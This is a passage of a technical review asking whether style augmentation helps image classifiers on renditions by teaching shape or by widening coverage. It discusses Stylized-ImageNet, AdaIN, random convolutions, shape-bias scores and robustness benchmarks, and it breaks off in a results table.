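# Style augmentation and synthetic renditions: do they teach shape or supply missing coverage?

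## Photographs, renditions and two explanations of why augmentation helps

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1,281,167 labelled training images in 1,000 classes such as dog breeds, vehicles and household objects. During training, the network predicts the label of each image, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights so that wrong predictions become rarer. Nobody specifies which features of the image the network should use. If fur alone is enough to separate a tabby cat from an elephant, nothing in the procedure favours the animal's outline.

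Data augmentation means altering the training images while keeping their labels. Ordinary augmentations are mild, such as mirroring a photograph, cropping it or shifting its colours. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the network gets another example without any extra labelling. The augmentations discussed here go much further. Some repaint a photograph in the style of a painting or replace its surface patterns with random ones. Others use a second neural network to distort it, or add pictures from an image generator. None of them adds real, labelled paintings or sketches.

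That omission matters because ImageNet contains almost nothing but photographs. A rendition is a non-photographic depiction of an object, such as a painting, a cartoon, an embroidery or a toy. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", but some renditions were included anyway. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to tell natural images from renditions and ran it on the training set. It marked 0.4% of the images as renditions with a strict threshold, which gives a lower bound, and 1.18% with its default threshold, or about 5,000 and 15,000 of the 1.28 million images. Renditions are therefore a shifted domain for an ImageNet classifier, meaning that they turn up at test time but hardly ever in training.

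*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) tested ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on 200 ImageNet classes. The network mislabelled 7.9% of ordinary photographs and 63.9% of renditions. Adding restyled copies of the training photographs reduced the error on renditions to 58.5%, but it is not obvious why this helped.

### The test sets

ImageNet-Sketch is the older of the two main test sets. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, restricting the search to black-and-white pictures. They took 100 results per class and manually deleted irrelevant images and those showing a similar but different class. They aimed for 50 images per class, 50,000 in all. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and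 rotated copies to reach the target, so some classes have fewer than 50 original images.

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R, with 30,000 renditions of 200 classes. They searched mainly Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "origami", "tattoo" and "plush object". Paid annotators then picked out the true examples, and graduate students checked their selections. Hendrycks and colleagues limited the dataset to 200 classes because renditions of some objects, such as radiators, are hard to find, and because few annotators could tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from an earlier collection, apparently ImageNet-Sketch, since the team had to discard mirrored duplicates. Gains on the two datasets are therefore not fully independent evidence.

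Two collections with fewer categories come from research on domain generalization, where a model is trained on several kinds of image and tested on another. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, which has 9,991 images of seven categories as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A model is usually trained on three of these domains and tested on the fourth, so its training data already include at least two kinds of rendition. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018) introduced DomainNet and described it as by far the largest dataset of its type. It has six domains: real images, paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick drawings.

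All of these sets contain some images from the opposite domain, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that in several, including ImageNet-R, the share is at least 5%. Photographs in a set of renditions, for example, raise the score of a classifier trained only on photographs.

### Accuracy in 2026

Recent models have error rates well below the earlier 63.9%. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, trained on billions of social-media images and videos. A linear classifier trained on ImageNet on top of the frozen encoder reaches 89.3% accuracy on ImageNet, 94.4% on ImageNet-R and 72.9% on ImageNet-Sketch. In the same comparison, DINOv3, an encoder trained without labels or captions, reaches 91.1% on ImageNet-R and 71.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. In *MoE-ViE*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on 3.5 billion image-text pairs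 and tested them without any ImageNet training, by matching each image to the class name that fits it best. Their largest model reaches 96.2% on ImageNet-R, and the two strongest other models in their comparison reach 96.5% and 96.6%.

All three of these models score about 85% on ImageNet itself, but comparing that with their ImageNet-R scores makes renditions look easier than they are, because ImageNet-R has only 200 labels to choose from and ImageNet has 1,000. ImageNet-Sketch uses all 1,000 labels, and the Xray encoder's accuracy on it is 16 points lower than on photographs. Part of that gap may come from the test itself, since a black-and-white sketch often leaves out the details that distinguish two breeds of terrier.

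Restyling does not appear to have contributed to the Xray result, since the augmentations in its recipe are brightness and saturation jitter, mirroring and blur. The biggest change since 2020 has been in the training data, and web-scale collections contain many renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 7.9% of the images in a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, a public set of captioned web images, were renditions, or about 16 million pictures. High accuracy on ImageNet-R in 2026 therefore comes mostly from models that have already seen renditions in training. The question of why augmentation helps concerns models that have seen almost none.

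### Error, gap and effective robustness

Top-1 error is the share of test images for which the network's most confident label is wrong, and top-1 accuracy is the share for which it is right. The gap is the difference between accuracy on ordinary and shifted images, ideally over the same classes. For the ResNet-50 above, it is 63.9 − 7.9 = 56.0 percentage points.

The gap between photographs and renditions can shrink even when a network gets worse at both. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images with tiny perturbations chosen to fool it, reduced the gap to 43.5 points, but error rose to 25.1% on photographs and 68.6% on renditions. Accuracy on renditions alone can also mislead, because a network that is better at everything will be better at renditions too.

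Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that allows for this. They took 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet with no special attention to robustness, and plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy. After a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points lie close to a straight line. The line gives a function β, the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model with a given ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a model *f* is what it achieves beyond that:

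ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues illustrate the need for effective robustness with one model that scores 80% and 75% on the two sets, and another that scores 90% and 76%. Suppose, with invented values, that the line predicts shifted accuracies of 70% for the first model and 80% for the second. Then the first has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4, even though the second scores one point higher on the shifted set.

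Effective robustness can also rise when a model's standard and shifted accuracy both fall, so Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes. A useful intervention should be positive on both measures. The adversarial training above had a relative robustness of −4.7 points on ImageNet-R.

When an earlier study applied these measures to 204 models, only training on larger and more varied datasets helped on several natural shifts, and even that did not always help. Hendrycks and colleagues presented their ImageNet-R results as clear evidence against the view that augmentation cannot help with natural shifts. The two findings are compatible because the natural shifts in the earlier study consist of new photographs and video frames, where texture is much as it was in training, while ImageNet-R consists of pictures with different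 texture.

### The shape-bias score

Accuracy doesn't measure whether augmentation changes the cues a network relies on, so a separate measure is needed. The usual one comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They define texture as an image region whose statistics are roughly the same throughout, such as fur or a wall of identical bottles, and shape as the set of contours that describe an object's form, including inner contours as well as the silhouette. It helps to distinguish global shape, the whole outline and layout, from local shape, the form of small parts such as an ear or a wheel.

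The measure uses cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The shape-bias score is the fraction of answers that name the shape class, counting only answers that name either the shape class or the texture class.

In an invented example, a network assigns 240 of 1,000 such images to the shape class, 560 to the texture class and 200 to other classes. Its score is 240 / (240 + 560) = 30%. After retraining, the counts are 180, 60 and 760. The score rises to 180 / (180 + 60) = 75%, although the network assigns fewer images to the right shape class than before. A higher score means that, of the images assigned to either the shape or the texture class, a larger share went to the shape class. It does not by itself show that the network has become better at recognising shapes.

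### Two explanations

According to the shape explanation, augmentation helps because it makes the network recognise objects by shape. Texture is a good guide to the class of a photographed object, so a network trained on photographs comes to depend on it. A charcoal drawing of a dog keeps the contours but loses the fur texture that such a network depends on. Stylized-ImageNet gives each training photograph the style of a random painting, so texture no longer predicts the label and the network has to use something else. Geirhos and colleagues reported that training a ResNet-50 on these images raised its shape-bias score from 22% to 81%, and they attributed its improved robustness to the shape-based representation. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly attributed their gains on ImageNet-R to biasing networks away from natural textures.

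The coverage explanation does not require the network to change which cues it uses. Networks do well on the kinds of image covered in training and badly on others, and augmentation widens the range covered. This explanation has two forms. Matching coverage means that the added images resemble the test images. For example, a photograph repainted in oils looks somewhat like an oil painting, so real oil paintings are no longer unfamiliar. Broad coverage means that the added images vary so widely in appearance that a test rendition is just one more variation, even if nothing in training looked much like it.

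Standard networks did poorly on silhouettes and edge drawings. Geirhos and colleagues themselves noted that this could mean the networks make little use of shape, or only that such pictures have statistics absent from the networks' training images. The second possibility points towards coverage. Because of this ambiguity, they turned to cue-conflict images, which look more like natural ones.

The effect of coverage is easy to demonstrate with real renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, on 57 million web images from which they had filtered out the renditions. Its average accuracy over seven rendition test sets was 22%. A model trained on an equally large random sample of web images reached 41%, and a model trained with renditions in place of 13 million of the photographs came within a point of that. Accuracy on natural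 images was between 36.9% and 37.6% for all three models. Matching coverage is therefore enough to produce gains much larger than those of style augmentation. But the coverage explanation has to claim that a repainted photograph works as a substitute for a real painting, which the experiment does not show. The first model's 22% accuracy also shows that photographs alone taught it something that carried over to renditions.

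### Where the predictions differ

Suppose a researcher increases a network's use of shape by changing the architecture or the training objective, without changing how the training images look. If shape use explains the benefit, accuracy on renditions should rise about as much as it does when augmentation increases shape use by the same amount. If either form of the coverage explanation is right, accuracy should barely change, because the network has seen no new appearances. Wang and colleagues tried something close to this when they introduced ImageNet-Sketch. They attached side classifiers to an early layer, each predicting the label from a small patch, and penalised the network when those predictions were correct. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.0% to 13.1% for AlexNet, an early and weak network. This small gain is not strong evidence against the shape explanation, because a network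 can rely less on local patches without relying much more on outlines.

Augmenting with styles that look nothing like the test images can help distinguish the two forms of coverage. If augmentation helps by matching the test images, the gain should shrink as the added styles become less like real paintings and sketches. If it helps through breadth, a large pool of strange styles should work well and a small pool should do little. The shape explanation also allows strange styles to work, as long as they break the link between texture and class and leave the contours legible. Success with strange styles would therefore be evidence against matching coverage only.

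Results on shifts in geometry are harder to interpret. A caricature changes an object's proportions, and a new camera angle changes its outline. Changing textures adds no examples of either, so under the coverage explanation it should not help unless the augmentation also bends contours. A network that had learned object shape roughly as humans do should show some benefit. A network that had learned only the outlines typical of photographs might show none, or do worse, and an advocate of the shape explanation could accept that result by adopting a narrower definition of shape.

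The fourth test removes real renditions from the training data of a text-to-image generator. These generators learn from captioned web images, including real paintings and sketches, so a classifier trained on their output may be learning from those renditions indirectly. If the gain comes from matching coverage, the removal should eliminate most of it. If it comes from shape use or broad coverage, the gain should survive to the extent that the generator still produces varied textures on recognizable objects. A generator trained without sketches may well produce fewer such textures, though, so a fair test has to check its output after the removal.

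Both explanations can be true at once. Geirhos and colleagues argued that random styles turn texture into a nuisance, which is itself a claim about coverage. When every class appears in many unrelated textures, texture is a poor predictor of the class, and contours are among the few cues left. Broad coverage would then cause the gain by making the network rely on shape. Whether the gain requires this reliance on shape would remain in dispute. A network might instead learn each class separately in many textures, with its shape-bias score rising as a by-product, and ImageNet-R results alone might not distinguish it from a network that relies on shape.

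## Repainting photographs with neural style transfer

Neural style transfer combines two images into one that has the objects and layout of the first and the colours and textures of the second. The original method adjusts the pixels of the output over hundreds of steps until its features inside a neural network match those of both sources. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, timed it at about 14 seconds for a 256-pixel image. At that speed, restyling ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would take one graphics card about 210 days. Their own method, AdaIN, takes 0.027 seconds per image, so the same job would take under ten hours. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) reports times of 0.020 seconds for AdaIN and over a minute for the original method on a recent laptop.

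### How AdaIN works

Adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN) first passes the photograph and the painting through an encoder made up of the early layers of VGG-19, a pretrained image classifier. The encoder turns each image into a stack of channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one visual pattern, such as a certain kind of brushstroke, appears at each location.

For every channel, AdaIN computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over all locations, separately for the two images. It subtracts the photograph's mean from the photograph's values and divides by the photograph's standard deviation. Then it multiplies the result by the painting's standard deviation and adds the painting's mean:

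AdaIN(*x*, *y*) = σ(*y*) · (*x* − μ(*x*)) / σ(*x*) + μ(*y*)

Here *x* is a channel of the photograph and *y* is the same channel of the painting. A second network, the decoder, converts the altered channels back into pixels.

Suppose a channel has only two locations, where the photograph's values are 2 and 6. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2, so normalising gives −1 and +1. If the painting's channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, the new values are 7 and 13. The second location still has the higher value. AdaIN preserves the photograph's layout because it rescales a whole channel at once and keeps its values in the same order.

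A coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With *f* for the encoder, *g* for the decoder, *c* for the photograph and *s* for the painting, the output is:

*T*(*c*, *s*, α) = *g*((1 − α) *f*(*c*) + α AdaIN(*f*(*c*), *f*(*s*)))

At α = 0 the decoder approximately reproduces the photograph, and at α = 1 it applies the style in full. At α = 0.5, the two values in the example would be 4.5 and 9.5.

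A mean and a standard deviation contain no information about where anything is in the painting, so the painting's objects should not appear in the output. When Huang and Belongie instead gave the decoder the painting's complete features alongside the photograph's, the outlines of painted objects were clearly visible in the result. Such outlines would be a serious fault in augmentation, since a photograph of a bus might acquire the outline of a horse while keeping the label "bus".

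Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on about 80,000 photographs and a similar number of paintings. The training objective penalised differences between the features of the output image and the altered channels that the decoder had received. It also penalised differences between the output and the painting in channel means and standard deviations at four layers of VGG-19. Real paintings therefore influence the result both through the style image and through what the decoder learned in training.

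### Building Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues used AdaIN to create Stylized-ImageNet (SIN). They took the styles from 79,434 paintings in Painter by Numbers, a collection on the data-science site Kaggle. They left out paintings smaller than 224 × 224 pixels, cropped each of the others to the largest possible square, and shrank it to that size. They stylized each photograph once, with a randomly chosen painting and α = 1.0, so each painting was used for about 16 training photographs on average. They stylized the validation photographs in the same way, so that networks could also be tested on SIN.

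Styles were drawn without regard to the photograph's class, so a tabby cat and a school bus were equally likely to receive the same brushwork. On the dataset's code page, *Stylized ImageNet*, Geirhos describes the global shapes as "more or less" intact and the local textures as heavily distorted.

The paintings have no ImageNet labels, so each stylized image keeps the label of its photograph. If the style of a painted dog is applied to a photograph of a bus, the network is trained to label the result "bus" and learns nothing about how painters depict dogs. The method therefore adds only the colour and texture statistics of real renditions. It keeps the photograph's contours, so SIN cannot cover the ways artists change shapes, such as by simplifying a paw or lengthening a neck.

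*Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) applies AdaIN with the same collection of paintings to synthetic training images. It justifies using paintings by their variety and the irregular, unrealistic textures they should introduce, which is an argument for broad coverage rather than resemblance to art. Whether the content and size of the style pool matter is a separate experimental question.

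### What networks learned from it

Geirhos and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet with one trained on SIN. They mostly used top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's top five guesses. The ImageNet network scored 92.9% on photographs but only 16.4% on SIN. The SIN network scored 79.0% on SIN and 82.6% on photographs, although it was trained on no unaltered photographs.

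The shape explanation predicts this asymmetry, because a network that has learned contours will detect them in photographs too. But broad coverage would also produce it, since natural fur and metal may be just two more textures to the network. Some of the 82.6% accuracy on photographs may also be left over from earlier training. Geirhos and colleagues started their SIN training from a network already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results than starting from random weights. Sixty further passes through SIN probably overwrote much of what that network had learned, but not necessarily all of it.

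Geirhos and colleagues used the slow, original form of style transfer to make the cue-conflict images for the test in which the shape-bias score rose from 22% to 81%, so that the result would not depend on AdaIN alone. But both methods produce repainted photographs, and only the SIN network had been trained on those. As a check, the researchers also filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another, which needs no style transfer. The SIN network still gave more shape answers than the ImageNet network, but the difference is harder to interpret because shape and texture are not clearly separate in these images and ordinary networks already showed less texture bias on them.

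Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on SIN and ImageNet together, then trained one of them further on ImageNet alone and called it Shape-ResNet. The table gives results for all four training schemes. The detection column shows how well an object detector built on each network locates objects in Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. The last column gives the average error over the 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, fog and blur, in the ImageNet-C test set.

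| Training | ImageNet top-1 accuracy (%) | Pascal VOC detection score | Mean corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| SIN | 60.18 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet | 74.59 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet, then ImageNet | 76.72 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues credited shape for the rise in detection scores from 70.7 to 75.1. They argued that bounding boxes follow the outlines of objects, so a network that represents outlines should place them better. The network trained only on SIN fits this explanation poorly, because it had a shape-bias score of 81% but detected objects no better than the ImageNet network. However, it also recognised photographs far less accurately than the ImageNet network, so shape may have helped it match that network at detection. The detection scores alone therefore don't settle whether shape was responsible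 for the rise.

Shape-ResNet's advantage of 0.59 points on ImageNet is even weaker evidence. It started as a network already trained on ImageNet, then trained for 45 epochs on the combined data and another 60 on ImageNet. The comparison network was a standard published one without this extra training, and longer training might account for a difference of that size.

The corruption results follow a similar pattern to the detection results. Training on SIN alone reduced the error under Gaussian noise from 79.8 to 71.2, but raised the error on images with altered brightness from 56.6 to 79.0, and the average error was slightly worse than with ordinary training. Some of these increases reflect the network's lower accuracy on photographs in general. Training on both datasets lowered the error for 13 of the 15 corruptions. Coverage easily explains why combining photographs with repainted photographs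 gave the best result. The shape explanation also fits if we assume that a network needs some texture too.

The results on blurred images are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that SIN networks recognise global shape. In a separate experiment, Geirhos and colleagues applied several distortions at increasing strength. The SIN network did better than the ImageNet network on almost all of them, including noise and reduced contrast, but worse on blur. On ImageNet-C, too, its error on out-of-focus images was higher, at 88.8 compared with 74.7. Moderate blur removes fine texture but preserves the overall outline and layout, so a network that relied on global shape should have had an advantage. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that paintings contain unusually many fine details and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. If so, it had learned a particular kind of contour and did badly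 on images that lacked it.

None of these tests used real renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-R, which consists of real renditions, and found that training on restyled copies of images reduced the error by 5.4 points.

### The control with small patches

SIN might still contain enough local information for a network to classify images without using larger structures. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that process an image only as small patches. A BagNet-9 uses patches of 9 × 9 pixels and cannot use their positions relative to one another. Even in the largest version, each patch is 33 × 33 pixels and covers only about 2% of a 224 × 224 image. The top-5 accuracies below are for networks tested on the dataset they were trained on, except in the last column.

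| Network | ImageNet (%) | SIN (%) | Trained on SIN, tested on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

Patches of 33 pixels are nearly enough to classify photographs, where BagNet-33 trails the full ResNet-50 by 6.5 points. On SIN it trails by 30.1 points, and BagNet-9 falls from 70.0% on photographs to 10.0%. Stylization therefore removes most of the class information in small patches. Since the ResNet-50 reaches 79.0% on SIN, it must be combining information over larger distances and can't have merely learned a new set of local textures.

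However, this control tests the dataset and doesn't show which features the ResNet-50 combines. A region of 60 or 80 pixels might hold a wheel or an animal's face, and a network could recognise several such parts without representing the whole outline. BagNet-33 still classifies almost half of the SIN images correctly, so local shape must be fairly informative there. The BagNet results also don't show what a SIN-trained network does with an ordinary photograph, where texture is useful again.

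### A new style at every pass

SIN is a fixed copy, so a network trained on it gets each photograph in the same style at every pass. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) points out that drawing a new style each time would be preferable. Jackson, Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues had already done this in *Style Augmentation* (2018), using a different style-transfer network. Its style predictor summarises a painting as an embedding, a list of 100 numbers. A second network redraws the photograph, normalising each channel and then applying a scale and shift that a learned function computes from the embedding. AdaIN is similar, but takes the scale and shift directly from the painting's channels.

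Jackson and colleagues then dispensed with the paintings. They computed the embeddings of the Painter by Numbers collection once, took their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and drew random embeddings from a normal distribution with these values. To control the strength, they mixed the random embedding with the photograph's own, *P*(*c*):

*z* = α 𝒩(μ, Σ) + (1 − α) *P*(*c*)

The supply of styles is then unlimited, although their distribution roughly matches that of real paintings. Restyling took 2 milliseconds per image and lengthened training by about 6%. In a search on a small dataset of photographs, α = 0.5 with unaltered images mixed in worked best, which is a milder treatment than SIN's.

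Their main test used the Office dataset, which has photographs of 31 kinds of office objects from three sources: Amazon product listings, a good camera and a webcam. They trained on two sources and tested on the third. With the Amazon images as the test set, an InceptionV3 network reached 18.3% accuracy without augmentation and 25.4% with random styles. Seven conventional augmentations, such as flips, rotations and colour changes, gave 16.0%, and combining them with random styles gave 28.6%. The combination was best for every network and every pair of sources. Random styles alone were less dependable and twice made a VGG16 network slightly worse.

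Jackson and colleagues also tested whether random changes to colour, contrast and brightness would work as well as random styles. Colour changes raised accuracy on the three test sources from 68.4%, 72.1% and 15.2% to 72.6%, 85.0% and 18.5%, while random styles raised it to 76.5%, 89.3% and 21.5%. Colour changes alone gave between half and three quarters of the benefit, and they barely change texture. The 3 to 4 point advantage of random styles is somewhat uncertain, because InceptionV3 without augmentation scored 72.1% on the camera images here but 78.9% in the main experiment. All three sources consist of photographs, so these results concern cameras and backgrounds more than renditions.

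Jackson and colleagues tested style augmentation on a different task, estimating the distance to each point in a street scene. They trained a network on 65,000 images from a video game and tested it on real photographs. Random styles reduced the relative error from 0.280 to 0.256, compared with 0.266 for conventional augmentation. This task has no object classes, so the network can't have improved by learning to classify by shape. Broad coverage explains the gain more naturally, although the network may also have started to rely more on the layout of the scene.

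On ImageNet, random styles reduced accuracy, as SIN had. Jackson and colleagues took this as a sign that texture predicts the label especially well in ImageNet. They also noted that a style-transfer network learns to change an image in ways that barely affect the deeper layers of a trained VGG classifier, and that augmentation teaches the new network to tolerate the same changes. For a network trained on the few thousand Office images, some of the benefit may therefore come from the much larger dataset used to train VGG.

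### Styles from other photographs

Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021), in *How to augment your ViTs?*, developed StyleAug, a version of style augmentation for vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, whereas a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 first combines information within small neighbourhoods. StyleAug uses AdaIN, but takes the style from another photograph in the same training batch. It then blends the result with the original image, using a random weight that is nearly always between 0.4 and 0.6. The labels stay reliable because about half of the original image remains.

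The training objective has an extra term. For each photograph *x*, the network sees the original and two differently restyled versions, and it pays a penalty when its three predictions *p*, *p*₁ and *p*₂ disagree:

loss = classification loss on *x* + 12 · JSD(*p*, *p*₁, *p*₂)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the three sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they move away from their average. Umakantha and colleagues trained a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet, with and without this term, and compared StyleAug with several other augmentations.

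For the transformer, StyleAug with the consistency term gave the highest accuracy on both ImageNet and corrupted images, and the highest shape-bias score. Much of this came from the consistency term, which improved the transformer's accuracy with every augmentation and often added nearly 5 points on corrupted images. For the ResNet-50, StyleAug again produced the highest shape-bias score, but RandAugment and AugMix, which combine conventional image operations such as rotation and colour changes, gave better accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted images.

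Umakantha and colleagues did not test their StyleAug networks on paintings or sketches. Doing so could have been a good check on matching coverage, because StyleAug takes its styles from photographs and adds nothing from real art.

### Several styles in one image

AdaIN normally gives an entire image one style. Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, instead divided each image into Voronoi cells. They placed random points on the image and assigned every pixel to the nearest point, forming irregular polygons. They gave each cell the style of a different painting from Painter by Numbers. The cell boundaries don't follow the outlines of objects, so parts of the same car may have different styles.

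Hamscher and colleagues studied semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area where prediction and truth agree by the area that either covers, for each class, and averages the results over the classes. Cue-conflict images are not useful for this task, so they measured shape bias by testing each network on images with the surfaces smoothed and the edges preserved, and on images cut into patches that were then shuffled. They scaled the two results to a comparable range and divided the smoothed result by the sum of both to get the shape score.

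The table shows results for DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The robustness score is the average mIoU on corrupted images as a percentage of the mIoU on ordinary images.

| Training images | mIoU on ordinary images (%) | Shape score (%) | Robustness score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.4 | 48.2 | 27.1 |
| One style per image | 59.9 | 77.0 | 27.0 |
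| 16 cells, all restyled | 63.4 | 78.5 | 53.9 |
| 16 cells, about half restyled | 71.1 | 65.7 | 45.9 |
| Strongly smoothed, edges preserved | 45.6 | 85.8 | 30.6 |

Using one style per image raised the shape score by almost 29 points but did not improve robustness. Going from one style to 16 cells raised the shape score by only another 1.5 points and doubled robustness. The network trained on smoothed images had the highest shape score in the table but was hardly more robust than the ordinary one. Its shape score is somewhat inflated, because the measure uses images of the kind the network was trained on. Hamscher and colleagues concluded that shape bias and robustness are correlated among networks trained on stylized images, but using one style per image produced most of the gain in shape score and none of the gain in robustness.

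A possible reason is that a single style replaces textures consistently. If AdaIN changes asphalt into one pattern and grass into another, the border between the patterns still marks the edge of the road. With Voronoi cells, many texture borders don't match any real edge in the scene, so the network has to learn to ignore sudden changes of texture. This would broadly cover a kind of variation that SIN lacks. Restyling only about half of the cells kept most of the robustness and lowered ordinary mIoU by only 3.3 points.

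SegFormer, a transformer, improved more with one style per image, which raised its robustness score from 32.5% to 57.5%, than with 16 cells, which raised it to 53.8%. DeepLabV3+ also did better with one style per image on PASCAL Context, a more varied collection of photographs. Its shape score there was 51.6% with ordinary training, 74.6% with one style per image and 58.4% with 16 cells. Losing texture affected some classes in that dataset much more than others. With one style per image, the score for sheep fell from 54.3% to 32.6%, but the score for bicycles, which have a distinctive frame and almost no surface, fell only from 55.2% to 53.3%.

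## Randomizing texture with random filters, mixed statistics and colour distortion

Stylized-ImageNet takes its textures from tens of thousands of paintings, so its benefits might depend on a resemblance to art. Other techniques change the look of a photograph without using artwork, by applying random filters to the pixels, exchanging statistics between training images inside the network, or distorting colours and adding noise and blur. If networks trained on photographs with these techniques also improve on sketches, the gain can't require the statistics of art.

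### Random convolutions

A convolution replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, using the same weights across the image. Networks such as ResNet-50 learn their weights during training. In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) instead filtered photographs with randomly drawn weights and trained a classifier on the results. They called the technique RandConv.

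For each image, RandConv picks a filter width *k* of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels. It then draws the weights Θ from a normal distribution:

Θ ~ 𝒩(0, 1/(3*k*²))

RandConv filters a photograph *I* with random weights Θ to produce *I* ∗ Θ, where ∗ is convolution. Each of the three output colours depends on all three input colours in a *k* × *k* patch, so it is a sum of 3*k*² terms. Dividing the variance of the weights by 3*k*² keeps the output in about the same range as the input. RandConv draws new weights every time, so the supply of textures is unlimited, and it doesn't need a style pool or a second trained network.

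Xu and colleagues tested two variants. With replacement, the network sees the original photograph half of the time and a filtered one otherwise. With mixing, it sees a blend of the two, with α drawn evenly between 0 and 1:

α *I* + (1 − α)(*I* ∗ Θ)

They also added a consistency loss. The network labels three differently filtered versions of each photograph, and the loss penalises its predictions *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for departing from their average *p̄*:

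loss = classification loss on one version + 10 · [KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p̄*) + KL(*p*₂ ‖ *p̄*) + KL(*p*₃ ‖ *p̄*)]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Xu and colleagues modelled this loss on the one in AugMix, an earlier method that combines conventional image operations.

A single row of grey pixels shows what a filter does. Suppose a plain background has the value 2 and a finely striped object alternates between 6 and 8. The table shows the row before and after filtering with two sets of three weights, chosen for easy arithmetic. The row continues in the same way on both sides.

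| Weights | Background | Object |
|---|---|---|
| None (original row) | 2, 2, 2 | 6, 8, 6, 8, 6 |
| 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 4, 4, 6 | 11, 14, 14, 14, 14 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 2, 2, 6 | 4, 4, 10, 4, 10 |

The weights 0.5, 1, 0.5 erase the stripes, while 1, −1, 1 make them three times as strong and swap the light and dark ones. Either way, the object still differs from the background, although the edge between them is less clean.

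A RandConv filter can smear an edge only as far as the filter reaches, which for a 7-pixel filter is three pixels on each side in an image 224 pixels wide. The outline of a dog survives, while hairs thinner than the filter blend into their surroundings. A 1-pixel filter mixes only the colours within each pixel, so it recolours the image without moving any contour. Patterns much coarser than 7 pixels also survive, including a zebra's stripes in a close-up, and so do local shapes such as ears and wheels, so RandConv doesn't force a network to use the whole outline.

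Xu and colleagues supported the claim that shapes survive with a proof. They treated a shape as a cluster of similar patches and asked how much a random filter *f* stretches the distance between two patches *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ:

*r* = ‖*f*(*z*ᵢ) − *f*(*z*ⱼ)‖ / ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖

If the ratio *r* were the same for every pair of patches, filtering would preserve which patches are similar and which are different. The proof gives only a weak guarantee of this. For 1,000 patches and weights with a standard deviation of 1, its lower bound is 0.01 and its upper bound is 5.8, each holding with at least 90% probability. In a simulation on PACS images, the middle 80% of the ratios lay between 0.56 and 2.87, a narrower but still fivefold range. Some filters do destroy edges. For example, the weights 0.5, −1, 0.5 add up to zero, so they turn every flat region into 0, however light or dark it was.

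Random filters remain in use. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) applies four random layers in a row to medical scans and blends the result with the original.

### What random filters gain on sketches

For PACS, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows percentage accuracy on each held-out domain.

| Training | Photos | Art | Cartoons | Sketches |
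|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8 | 60.1 | 64.1 | 55.3 |
| All images in greyscale | 83.9 | 61.6 | 62.1 | 60.1 |
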